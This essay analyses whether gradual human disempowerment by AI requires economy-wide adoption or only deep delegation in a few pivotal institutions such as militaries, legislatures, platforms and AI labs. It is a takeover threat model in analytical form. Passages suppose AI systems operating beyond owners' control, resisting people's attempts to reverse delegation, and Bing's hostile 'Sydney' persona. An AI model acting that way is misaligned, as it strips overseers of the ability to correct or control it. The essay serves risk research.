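# Does gradual disempowerment need AI across the whole economy, or only in a few powerful institutions?

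## What is gradual disempowerment, and what does it mean to adopt AI?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Firms, ministries and individuals hand over work and decisions to AI one at a time, each for an ordinary reason such as cost or speed, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. This does not require a powerful system to escape its makers and quickly take control, which is the older picture of AI catastrophe.

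The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. A version appeared the same year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

### The argument in six claims

A person in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee on almost any street, although the farmers, shippers and baristas behind it have never heard of her. They work for pay, and she has money to pay them because the economy needs her labour. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to explain what they call implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes, spending or obedience.

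Their argument runs through six claims:

1. Economies, governments and similar systems satisfy human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them in line: explicit human action, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
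4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can worsen the rest. A company can turn economic power into influence over the regulations that bind it.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

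The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. To support them, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product and that pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If machines grow and ship the coffee and also do the buyer's job, the trade can continue, but it will follow the demand of whoever now has the money. The nearest precedent for states is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue, needs little tax from its citizens and tends to answer to them less. Redistribution could keep money in people's hands, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

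They distinguish two degrees of the outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks wealthy. Neither is permanent by definition, but permanence matters much to the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic means of restoring it. It notes that meaningful influence does not require people to supervise every action, but they must be able to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements through suitable institutions.

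The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the argument but thinks its six claims rely on an unstated seventh assumption. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that owners will increasingly let AI systems run without their direct control, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who do not. He is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he reads as assuming that whoever owns an AI system also controls it. If owners do keep control, all six claims could be true and some humans would still be in charge.

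The sociological objection comes from Jedlička (2026), who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that reinforces disempowerment and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition, open conflict, or countries adopting AI at different speeds. This fairly describes their emphasis. They do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why competition would wear it down.

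### Forerunners

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described this kind of slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019), before it was called gradual disempowerment. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and poor at pursuing the goals these stand in for, such as value to customers or actual safety. As institutions optimise harder for the measurable goals, human reasoning has less and less influence over where society is heading. He called this "going out with a whimper". In the second part of the post, which describes a more violent failure, he imagines leaders who find that they no longer control what their bureaucracies and armies do, despite their nominal authority.

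Andrew Critch moved the emphasis from single AI systems to competition between firms. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which companies automate management or engineering to keep up with rivals, until a group of them can do without people. Which firm or profession goes first matters little in these stories, because the pressure to produce drives all of them the same way. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, retells the story and summarizes its main step as a gradual handover of control under competitive pressure. Both works present the stories as illustrations, and neither estimates how many firms would have to take part.

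### Breadth and depth

The number of firms that have adopted AI depends on what counts as adoption. Breadth of adoption is the share of firms, workers or organisations that use AI at all. Depth of adoption is how much of an organisation's important work and decisions AI carries out, and how hard it would be for people to take them back.

The breadth of AI adoption doesn't determine its depth. Suppose a country has a thousand lenders. If all of them use a chatbot to polish their letters to customers, breadth is 100 per cent, but no borrower is treated differently. If only the three largest let a model decide who gets a loan, breadth is 0.3 per cent, but the model may decide whether most of the country's borrowers get loans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that some forecasters take the speed of uptake as a sign of fast change, since ChatGPT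 reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Others answer that the right comparison is how deeply the economy integrates the technology, not how many people sign up.

One of these lenders could adopt AI to different depths. The shallowest is occasional use. A loan officer asks a chatbot to summarise an applicant's bank statements, reads the summary, checks the statements too if something seems odd, and makes her own decision. Without the chatbot, she would work a little more slowly.

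An organization begins to rely on AI when it plans its work around having it. A model now checks income and credit history on every loan application and drafts a recommendation. The loan officer still makes the decision and sometimes overrules the draft, but the lender has set its staffing and promised response times expecting to have the drafts. If it lost the model, it would face a backlog of several weeks.

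With delegation, the model decides whether to approve or decline, and the letter goes out unless someone intervenes. People can still keep a good deal of control by choosing how much risk the lender will bear, examining samples and hearing appeals. Delegation is also not new. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that proposes a common way to describe what AI agents in finance may do, cites card-fraud systems that approve or decline a payment within milliseconds, inside pre-set rules. Few people would say that these systems disempower them.

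The last degree is delegation that the lender can no longer reverse. Suppose the experienced underwriters have retired and the lender has trained no new ones for ten years. Customers expect an answer in seconds, and the investors who buy the loans price them by the model's scores. The board still has the legal right to return lending decisions to people, but it lacks the staff, skills and time to do so, and a rival would take its customers while it tried. The delegation is then irreversible in practice, even if the model has an off switch. Hsu and colleagues use a related criterion in their scale of autonomy, which sorts agents partly by who or what takes over when the system cannot continue. Designating a person for that role achieves little if nobody is able to take over.

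Christiano made the same point on a larger scale in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. He said that once people have delegated work to a vast population of AI systems, they have no other options left, and the systems could stop them from undoing the change. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models delegation and human capability as two quantities that drive each other. Beyond a critical threshold in the model, the loss of capability reinforces itself and is irreversible. This result depends on how fast skills decay with disuse and recover with practice, and the paper recommends randomised trials to measure such effects. The model shows that a threshold could exist but does not establish where a real lender's would be.

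### Nominal approval

Reliance and delegation can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a person may sign off in both. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a loan-origination agent that pulls credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses for a person's approval before each entry in the lender's systems. Suppose the approving officer has 400 files to get through in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, and she approves them by reflex because the agent has nearly always been right. This is nominal approval, meaning human sign-off that almost never changes what the AI system proposed. Hsu and colleagues consider a system's stated level of autonomy false if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

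There is good reason to expect that people who approve AI decisions will often stop checking them carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review decades of research on automation and describe approval fatigue, in which users who face a stream of requests stop attending to what they approve. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. Over time they lose the skills they would need to disagree. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's work is a position paper, and much of its direct evidence on AI agents comes from software developers, some of it self-reported, so it is less certain how strongly the pattern holds among loan officers or generals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that approving every decision is the strongest form of control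 but the slowest, and that it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises.

A low rejection rate alone does not prove that approval is nominal, since a good model's recommendations should rarely be rejected. A lender could find out by slipping some plainly bad recommendations into the queue and counting how many the officers catch. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which describes "fictional human oversight", similarly recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers have the power to change outcomes, instead of just a statement that a human is in the loop. Until organisations run such tests, a lender's claim that its staff make the decisions is weak evidence of how deeply it has adopted AI.

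### Which institutions are pivotal?

Deep adoption matters more in pivotal institutions, which are organisations whose decisions change outcomes for very many others who cannot easily avoid or replace them. A small regional lender is not pivotal. If it delegates every decision to AI and decides badly, its applicants can go to another lender, and there is little effect on the rest of the country. Three tests help identify pivotal institutions.

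Reach is the number of people whose circumstances change when the organisation changes a decision, including people who never deal with it directly. Difficulty of replacement is how much money and time those people would need to go elsewhere. A popular restaurant chain has great reach but is not pivotal for a country, because it is easy to replace. The only clinic in a mountain valley is hard to replace but serves too few people to be pivotal. The remaining test is the organisation's effect on the rules others live under. Legislatures and regulators make such rules openly, while a private company can influence them by lobbying or can set terms that everyone in its market has to accept. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry's long campaign, which used economic power to influence government policy and public attitudes.

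All three are matters of degree, and an organisation can gain or lose on any of them. The test of rules is especially important because an organisation that shapes rules can spread the harm from its mistakes beyond its own customers. A large lender that misprices loans harms its borrowers, but if it also shapes lending law, it can make the mistake harder for anyone to correct.

### Two hypotheses

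On the broad hypothesis, people keep their influence as long as most of the economy and the state still need them. Implicit alignment is spread over millions of jobs, tax payments and purchases, so automating a few institutions cannot remove it. People lose their leverage only when AI can do most kinds of work and most employers use it. Several accounts describe the scenario this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway from widespread AI use to job losses, and then to people being unable to afford to live. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* describes a hammer factory that must replace its workers because a competitor has done so, then extends the example to every company and every job.

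On the narrow hypothesis, far fewer people and institutions hold influence. Most firms and workers have never decided a country's laws, credit, weapons or sources of news, and workers could all keep their jobs while the institutions that do decide these things pass beyond human control. Deep and irreversible delegation to AI in a few pivotal institutions would then be enough for disempowerment. Christiano's post gives this view some support in passing. It assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI", but adds that with faster progress much the same basic problems would occur inside an AI laboratory. In the comments, Carl Shulman pressed him to say more plainly that such stories end with AI systems in control of military force, and Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence.

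The broad hypothesis, that gradual disempowerment needs AI across the whole economy, would be weakened by evidence that people had lost control of major public decisions while employment stayed high. The narrow hypothesis, that AI in a few powerful institutions is enough, would be weakened if voters, courts, customers or rival firms repeatedly forced deeply automated institutions to change course. Jedlička's objection applies to both, because opponents would have years to organise while AI spread slowly across a whole economy, and if only a handful of powerful institutions were involved, opponents could easily identify which ones to oppose.

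Kulveit and colleagues (2025) do not settle whether gradual disempowerment needs AI across the whole economy or only in a few powerful institutions. They write that the loss of influence will come mainly from more competitive machine alternatives to humans in "almost all societal functions". This suggests broad adoption, but an alternative can be available without being used. They also describe economic power being used to gain political power, and a few large companies might be enough for that. They do not say what share of firms, jobs or decisions would have to pass to AI, and they list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for research. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated that question and added that, even for military systems alone, gradual disempowerment still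 lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it.

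## Which parts of the argument need broad adoption, and which need only a few institutions?

The mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe need different levels of AI adoption. A government depends on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could end one of these dependencies without ending the others. Some would end only if most employers in a country replaced their staff, while others would end if a single ministry or a few companies did.

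### Work and household spending

An employer that treats its staff badly can lose them to other employers or face a strike. Firms as a group need people as workers and as customers. Workers' pay makes up about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. AI would have to do most paid work in most industries to end this dependence.

A few institutions cannot end the economy's need for human workers by replacing their own staff. Suppose a country's armed forces and its largest banks, AI developers and platform companies employ 5 per cent of its workers and replace them all with AI. If those workers earned the average wage and nothing else changed, labour's share of GDP would fall from 60 per cent to 57. If they earned three times as much as everyone else, it would fall to about 52. The other 95 per cent of workers would still have jobs, and their employers would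 still need them.

Workers can lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. An accountant whose employer could switch to a cheaper AI system next month has little hope of a raise, even if the employer never switches. Her bargaining power depends on how many employers could replace her with AI, which surveys of current AI use do not measure. Some workers, such as dockworkers and train drivers, also have far more leverage than other groups of their size because their strikes force other businesses to stop. Automating a few ports and railways would therefore weaken workers more than automating the same number of jobs in most other industries.

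Rising wages would not be good evidence that workers are safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The model illustrates a possible path and does not predict dates. Still, the collapse comes only after automation has spread for some time, which fits the hypothesis that disempowerment needs AI across the whole economy.

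Household spending could also lose influence even if households kept their money, through dividends or state benefits, and firms still wanted to sell to them. Suppose households account for 70 of every 100 dollars in today's economy. A small group of automated firms then starts building factories and data centres for one another, and grows until the whole economy is ten times larger. If households spend twice as much as before, they are better off, but they account for only 140 of every 1,000 dollars. This would be relative disempowerment, and it could happen without anyone outside the growing firms adopting AI, though those firms would have to supply one another with nearly everything they need.

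### Tax revenue

A government that lives on taxes has reason to keep its citizens productive, which usually means paying for schools and leaving people some freedom to do business. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them.

AI would have to replace the income that the state taxes. A few firms could earn that income, since a state can tax a few companies as easily as millions of workers, but their profits would have to be enormous. Suppose a government collects 35 per cent of GDP in revenue and wants half of it to come from AI firms. If it takes 30 per cent of their profits, those profits must equal 58 per cent of GDP. If it takes 80 per cent, as a state that owns its oil fields might, profits of 22 per cent of GDP are enough.

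Profits on that scale have to come from customers. A small country that hosts a leading AI developer could live on the developer's sales abroad even if local firms hardly used AI. The world as a whole could not, because somebody has to buy what the AI firms sell.

### Soldiers, officials and the law

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, as when soldiers or police officers won't fire on a crowd. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government also cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. To remove these checks, AI would have to replace enough soldiers and police officers that refusals by the rest no longer affected the outcome.

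For this to happen, only a state's armed forces, police and intelligence services would have to adopt AI, and perhaps only some of their units. If a government can hold the capital with drones and automated surveillance, it matters little whether an infantry regiment 500 miles away would obey. But the automation would also have to cover much of the work of repairing, refuelling and arming the machines, because a force that needs thousands of technicians still depends on people who might refuse.

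A government with such a force would still need people to go to work, which limits how far it can restrict them. Duvenaud notes that this is partly why governments let people move about and manage their own affairs. He expects the pressure for repression to come from mass unemployment, when perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of people have time to agitate and the state could not survive if it let them all do so. On his account, a few institutions could provide the means of repression, but the motive would come from broad adoption. But many dictatorships have repressed people whose work they needed, so high employment is weak protection on its own.

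Lawmaking also involves few organisations. A country has one national legislature, and a few ministries and offices draft most of what it passes. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If legislators cannot understand the text they vote on, their approval becomes nominal.

Applying the law takes many people. Thousands of caseworkers, for example, have some discretion over whether families keep their benefits. But they may all work for one department, which can replace their judgement by buying a single AI system. Courts can still overturn the system's decisions, as long as the judges do not rely on similar systems themselves.

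The public's willingness to obey is harder to replace. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even collecting taxes and keeping order rely on widespread voluntary compliance. A government that lost this compliance could make up for it with surveillance and force, but it would need security services that obey.

### Media, capital and AI research

People influence culture by choosing what to read, believe and repeat. A few platform companies can take over much of that choice by ranking what people see first, so this part of the argument needs only a few adopters. Dissatisfied readers can look elsewhere, but switching helps less if the other outlets use the same AI models to write and select material.

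Kulveit and colleagues describe another limit on culture that is much harder to remove. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, because it needs living people to spread it. The limit fails only if AI systems can sustain the ideology without people. This would require a great many AI systems to take part in culture, although they could all run on a few companies' models.

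Microsoft's Bing Chat suggests how a pattern of AI behaviour could spread between companies. In early 2023 it sometimes behaved as "Sydney", an emotional and occasionally hostile character. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in models from other developers. They also acknowledge that Sydney did little harm and that developers now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour.

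Investors, lenders and company boards decide where capital goes. If AI systems made those decisions at a few of the largest funds and banks, they would influence which industries grew, even if the rest of the economy had barely adopted AI. But companies pay for much of their investment out of their own profits, and no fund or bank decides how they spend that money. Owners can also dismiss a manager, human or AI, if they understand enough to see that they should.

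Duvenaud doubts that ownership will protect people for long. He points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The example gives the narrow hypothesis only limited support, because industrialisation changed much of the English economy and the wealth the aristocrats missed went to other people. Duvenaud also admits that he cannot conclusively explain why humans would not keep collecting some small rent forever.

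The argument needs the fewest adopters in AI research, because a small number of companies train the most capable models. Researchers at these companies can object to a project, report it or resign. If AI did the research, they would lose this power. They are a tiny part of the workforce, but the change could affect everyone who uses the models, because research determines what the models can do and partly determines how they behave. Customers could still keep an older model or refuse a new one, unless competition forced them to adopt it.

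| Mechanism | What keeps institutions answerable now | What AI would have to replace | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' bargaining power | Employers need staff, who can strike or leave | Most paid work, or employers' need to hire people for it | Most employers; fewer in industries that can halt the others |
| Household spending | Firms need customers with money | Wages as the main source of income, or households as the main source of demand | Most employers, or a few firms that grow enormously |
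| Tax revenue | The state needs citizens' income | The income that the state taxes | A few very profitable firms with many customers |
| Power to refuse orders | Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to obey | Enough armed and support staff that refusals stop mattering | One state's security services |
| Making and applying law | Legislators, officials and judges use their own judgement, and the public mostly complies | Drafting and case decisions; enforcement where the public stops complying | A legislature, some departments and the courts |
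| What people read and watch | People choose what to believe and pass on | The selection of material; for a culture without people, its audience too | A few platforms for selection; a great many AI systems for a culture without people |
| Allocation of capital | Owners, boards and lenders choose what to fund | Investment decisions | A few funds and banks for outside finance; many firms for the rest |
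| AI research | Researchers can object, report or resign | Most research work | A few frontier developers |

### What oil states show about taxes

Rentier states are a test of whether losing the need for taxes is enough to make a government less responsive, because an oil industry can supply most of the revenue while employing few people.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares states that would rely on taxes from AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia, which is a rich country. The claim also misses the point of the comparison, since citizens can be well off and still have no say in how their country is run.

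The political scientist Michael Ross started much of the modern dispute with a 2001 article. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule. One explanation he tested was that oil governments reduce the pressure for democracy with low taxes and high spending. Another was that they spend oil money on internal security forces. The second has little to do with taxpayers' leverage, so a link between oil and dictatorship would not by itself confirm the tax mechanism.

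Comparing countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia and Norway differ in much besides oil, and those differences may explain why only one of them is a democracy. Economists often address this with country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself at other times. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a blog post on the dispute, describes them as a way to take account of a country's history, institutions and culture. Causation may also run the other way. The post cites work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on natural resources.

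Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied fixed effects to a much longer period, 1800 to 2006, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). This let them see what happened within countries as their resource wealth changed, and they found no evidence of a resource curse. In an earlier draft (2008), they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

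Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil has been a pronounced obstacle to democratic transitions since about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments capturing that profit. Ross's review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) similarly finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

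If Andersen and Ross are right, the size of a country's AI industry matters less than whether its government can get hold of the profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where foreigners initially own 60 per cent of the shares in its firms. Profits sent abroad reduce the government's tax base, but the foreign stake shrinks over time because the state collects a 30 per cent income tax, becomes the main domestic saver and buys new shares. A country that relies on foreign AI companies could therefore lose revenue for years, while one that owns or heavily taxes its own could come to resemble an oil state.

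Even the findings that support a resource curse mostly concern dictatorships that fail to become democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. An established democracy with a large income from AI may remain one too. But oil only makes a state less dependent on its people for taxes, and the state still needs them as soldiers and officials. Researchers disagree about whether less dependence on taxes is enough to weaken democracy. AI could end a state's need for people in several of these roles at once, and oil offers no precedent for that.

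### How small could a self-sustaining set of firms be?

A small group of firms could outgrow human demand only if it could manage without everyone else. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how this might happen, in a story about a "production web". AI management software lets companies negotiate and close deals faster than people can, so the most automated companies prefer to deal with one another. They form a group that covers materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company in the group develops an AI engineer that upgrades the management software. In time the group "can operate with no input from companies outside the web".

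The companies keep selling cheap goods to the public, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. In one version they abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, and in another some banks automate and keep the companies' business. Human boards of directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Critch and Russell identify the dangerous step as the point when the companies no longer need people to produce or buy goods. The companies then have no commercial reason to protect people.

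In Critch's story, the software spreads to nearly every industry before the web forms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story, and in its version automation also spreads everywhere before companies begin to trade only with each other. But a web might be able to form with much less adoption.

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex blog post that Critch cites as a forerunner, gives the smallest example, which involves only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

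In practice, two companies could not sustain themselves alone. To sustain itself, a set of firms must get every input from within the set or directly from nature, and it must produce at least as much of each input as it uses up. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 50 tonnes before it wears out, enough for five more robots. Each robot also needs a control chip, which neither firm makes. If the human-run supplier refuses to sell, robot production stops when the stock of chips runs out. The firms could build a chip factory, but it would need purified chemicals, specialised machinery and a great deal of electricity, and the producers of these have suppliers of their own.

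A production web can be small, but it must supply every input it cannot replace, because a single missing one gives people outside the web leverage over all of it. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), an economist's reply to Slate Star Codex, argues along these lines that robots cannot multiply without human approval if humans own the iron ore. The reply assumes that somebody will enforce the owners' rights. But in one version of Critch's story, governments find that they cannot shut the web down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

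None of these works estimates how large a complete web would have to be. A single conglomerate or state could own every step from the mine to the robot, but the web would have to include energy, mining, chemicals, chips, machinery, construction, transport and repair. Employment could stay high while a web became complete, because the web could leave out restaurants, schools, hospitals, shops and most offices, and most people in rich countries work in services of this kind.

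It is less clear why anyone would build an economic loop that serves no humans. Slate Star Codex argues that the first companies must sell to people, the next must sell to those companies, and so on, so every company ultimately serves human demand. Investors have no reason to pay for a loop that serves nobody, and one would form only by accident. But a government preparing for war might pay for one deliberately, because it would value factories that need no imports and have no workers who could strike. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a personal estimate of 50 per cent for the chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He expects the process to involve automating industries that can together sustain an economy without humans.

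Trade between AI systems would not by itself amount to a production web. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark asks what would happen if the AI agents on Moltbook, a website where they post messages to one another, had a currency to trade with or offered people money to do tasks. If the agents had to hire people, they would still depend on them.

A complete web could also remain under its shareholders' control, though everyone else would have lost their leverage as workers and customers.

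### Can a narrow start have broad effects?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble in one system can worsen the rest, because the economy, the state and culture affect one another whether or not the effect is good for people. Companies pay for advertising, buy media outlets and lobby politicians. States decide which contracts the courts enforce and what schools teach. Culture influences how people vote and which industries they are willing to work in.

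Through these connections, AI adoption by a few institutions can have broad effects, because the institutions they influence do not have to adopt AI themselves. A legislature that does not use AI can still pass a law that an AI company wrote for it. If the law lets police forces replace officers with machines, citizens lose some of their protection against the state, even though only a few organisations have automated anything.

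Attempts to protect one system can also put more strain on another. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect culture, it gains more control over what citizens hear. If voters get more direct power over the state, whoever can manipulate public opinion gains more power over it too.

Another part of the argument supports the broad hypothesis instead. Firms, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to replace people with AI, so human influence could decline in all three systems at once without the decline spreading from one to another. Some kinds of spread also require broad adoption first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives political instability after mass unemployment as its example of a second-order risk, and automating a few institutions would not cause mass unemployment.

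How far a narrow loss of influence would spread depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence over the economy, every 10 units lost there lead to a loss of 4 over the state, and every 10 lost over the state lead to a further loss of 5 over the economy. People would then lose 4 units over the state, then 2 more over the economy, then 0.8 more over the state, and so on. Each full round of losses is a fifth the size of the last, so the totals approach 12.5 units over the economy and 5 over the state. If each round were larger than the one before, even a small initial loss would keep growing until something outside this feedback loop stopped it. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure the strength of these effects, so they have not shown that a narrow start would lead to a general loss of influence.

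People can use the same connections to recover influence. Voters who still control the state can tax an automated company or break it up. Kulveit and colleagues mention that cultural stigma can cripple an industry's ability to attract talent. That would threaten an AI developer today, but not one whose research no longer needed people.

The case that AI in a few institutions is enough is strongest for the power to refuse orders, the making and application of law, the selection of media, and AI research. Weakening workers' bargaining power and the influence of household spending requires broad adoption, unless a few firms can form a complete production web, which would have to cover many industries. Tax revenue and the allocation of capital remain disputed. A few firms could pay most of a state's taxes, but the evidence from oil revenue is mixed on how that affects democracy, and a few funds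 could direct investment while their owners kept the power to stop them.

Most of the mechanisms that need AI in only a few institutions determine whether people can direct or resist their institutions. People's work and spending protect them in another way, by giving institutions a reason to keep them reasonably well off. People could therefore lose one protection without losing the other.

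## How can adoption be weighted by influence?

A survey that counts every organisation once gives a small regional lender as much weight as the country's largest. A more informative average would give each organisation an influence weight based on its effect on outcomes rather than its headcount.

Weighting adoption by influence takes only simple arithmetic, but choosing the weights is harder. Economists, network researchers and voting theorists measure different kinds of influence, and their weights can produce very different results for the same organisations.

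### Plain and weighted averages

We can score each organisation from 0 to 1 on how deeply it has adopted AI. The score is 0 if people do all its important work and make all its important decisions, and 1 if AI does all of this and people could not take it back. Nobody can measure this precisely, but rough scores are enough to show how weighting by influence changes the result.

Call the number of organisations N. Organisation i has depth dᵢ and influence weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one. The plain average P counts every organisation equally, and the weighted average W counts each by its influence:

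P = (1/N) × Σ dᵢ

W = Σ wᵢdᵢ

The gap between them depends on the covariance of weight and depth. Covariance is positive if organisations with more influence tend to have deeper adoption, and negative if they tend to have shallower adoption. It equals the average of the products wᵢdᵢ minus the product of the two averages. Since the weights sum to one, the average weight is 1/N, so:

Cov(w, d) = (1/N) × Σ wᵢdᵢ − (1/N) × P = (W − P)/N

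Multiplying both sides by N gives the identity:

W − P = N × Cov(w, d)

A plain average understates influence-weighted adoption only if influential institutions have adopted AI more deeply than the rest, and overstates it if they lag. If influence and depth of adoption are unrelated, the plain average is right even when three organisations hold nearly all the influence. The narrow hypothesis therefore needs evidence that the influential institutions have adopted AI deeply, as well as evidence that influence is concentrated.

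If 10 of 1,000 organisations hold half the influence and have a depth of 0.6, while the other 990 have a depth of 0.1, the plain average is (10 × 0.6 + 990 × 0.1)/1,000, or 0.105. The average weighted by influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.35, more than three times as high. If the 10 had a depth of 0.1 and the rest 0.6, the weighted average would still be 0.35, but the plain average would be 0.595.

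The result depends heavily on how much influence the 10 hold:

| Share of influence held by the 10 deep adopters | Weighted average depth |
|---|---|
| 1% (equal weights) | 0.105 |
| 15% | 0.175 |
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.60 |

AI use in these organisations is the same in every row. A researcher who could choose the weights freely could report almost any figure between 0.1 and 0.6, so the reliability of a weighted average depends on how well its weights are justified.

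Even with the right weights, an average can hide whether people could still take back control. A figure of 0.35 could mean that every organisation has a depth of 0.35, in which case people might still be able to take back control everywhere. It could also mean that organisations with 35 per cent of the influence have handed over everything for good and the others have never used AI. Reporting the share of influence held by organisations above a chosen depth helps distinguish these cases. In the first example, 1 per cent of organisations have a depth above 0.5, and they hold 50 per cent of the influence.

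### Weights from sales

The right weight depends on which part of the disempowerment argument is being studied. To study workers' bargaining power, one would weight employers by how many people they employ, and to study tax revenue, by their taxable profits. To study a government's power to repress, one would weight each unit by the share of the government's armed force it supplies.

Economists can weight a firm's effect on national output by its sales as a share of GDP. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that if one firm becomes slightly more productive, the economy's productivity rises by the firm's improvement multiplied by that share. For example, if a firm with sales worth 2 per cent of GDP becomes 1 per cent more productive, the economy becomes 0.02 per cent more productive. The calculation does not require knowing which firms supply which others.

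These weights sum to more than one because the value of steel counts once in the steelmaker's sales and again in the carmaker's. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) treats total sales as about twice GDP in practice. Dividing each firm's sales by total sales gives its influence weight.

Gabaix calculated that a few large firms can move a whole economy because firms are very unequal in size. The usual argument against this is that one firm's bad year cancels out another's good year. If a million firms of equal size each have independent swings of about 12 per cent a year, the economy does swing by only 0.012 per cent. But if their sizes follow the pattern found among American companies, it swings by about 1.4 per cent, which is large enough to matter.

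For the firms' mistakes to cancel out, they must also be independent. If a million small firms used the same AI model, they could all make the same mistake in the same week, and those mistakes would add up even though each firm is small. Sales weights can therefore support the broad hypothesis as well as the narrow one.

Gabaix then looked at the 100 largest American firms outside the oil industry, whose sales averaged 29 per cent of GDP. For each year, he took each firm's growth in sales per worker, subtracted the average growth of large firms, and added up the differences, weighting each by the firm's sales relative to GDP. In the simplest version, the sum is again the gap between a weighted and a plain average, but of growth rather than AI adoption, multiplied by the firms' total sales relative to GDP. The sum accounted for about a third of the fluctuations in US output growth.

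Gabaix calls this evidence "tentative", mainly because large firms may do well when the economy does well, rather than the other way round. He tried several ways of removing such common causes but acknowledges that no general solution exists. He also expects large firms to matter more outside the United States. For example, the combined sales of Samsung and Hyundai equalled 22 per cent of South Korea's GDP.

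Sales equal to 29 per cent of GDP are roughly 15 per cent of all sales, so the 100 firms would have about 15 per cent of the influence. If they had a depth of 0.6 and all other firms 0.1, the weighted average would be about 0.17. The unweighted average would barely differ from 0.1, since the country has millions of firms.

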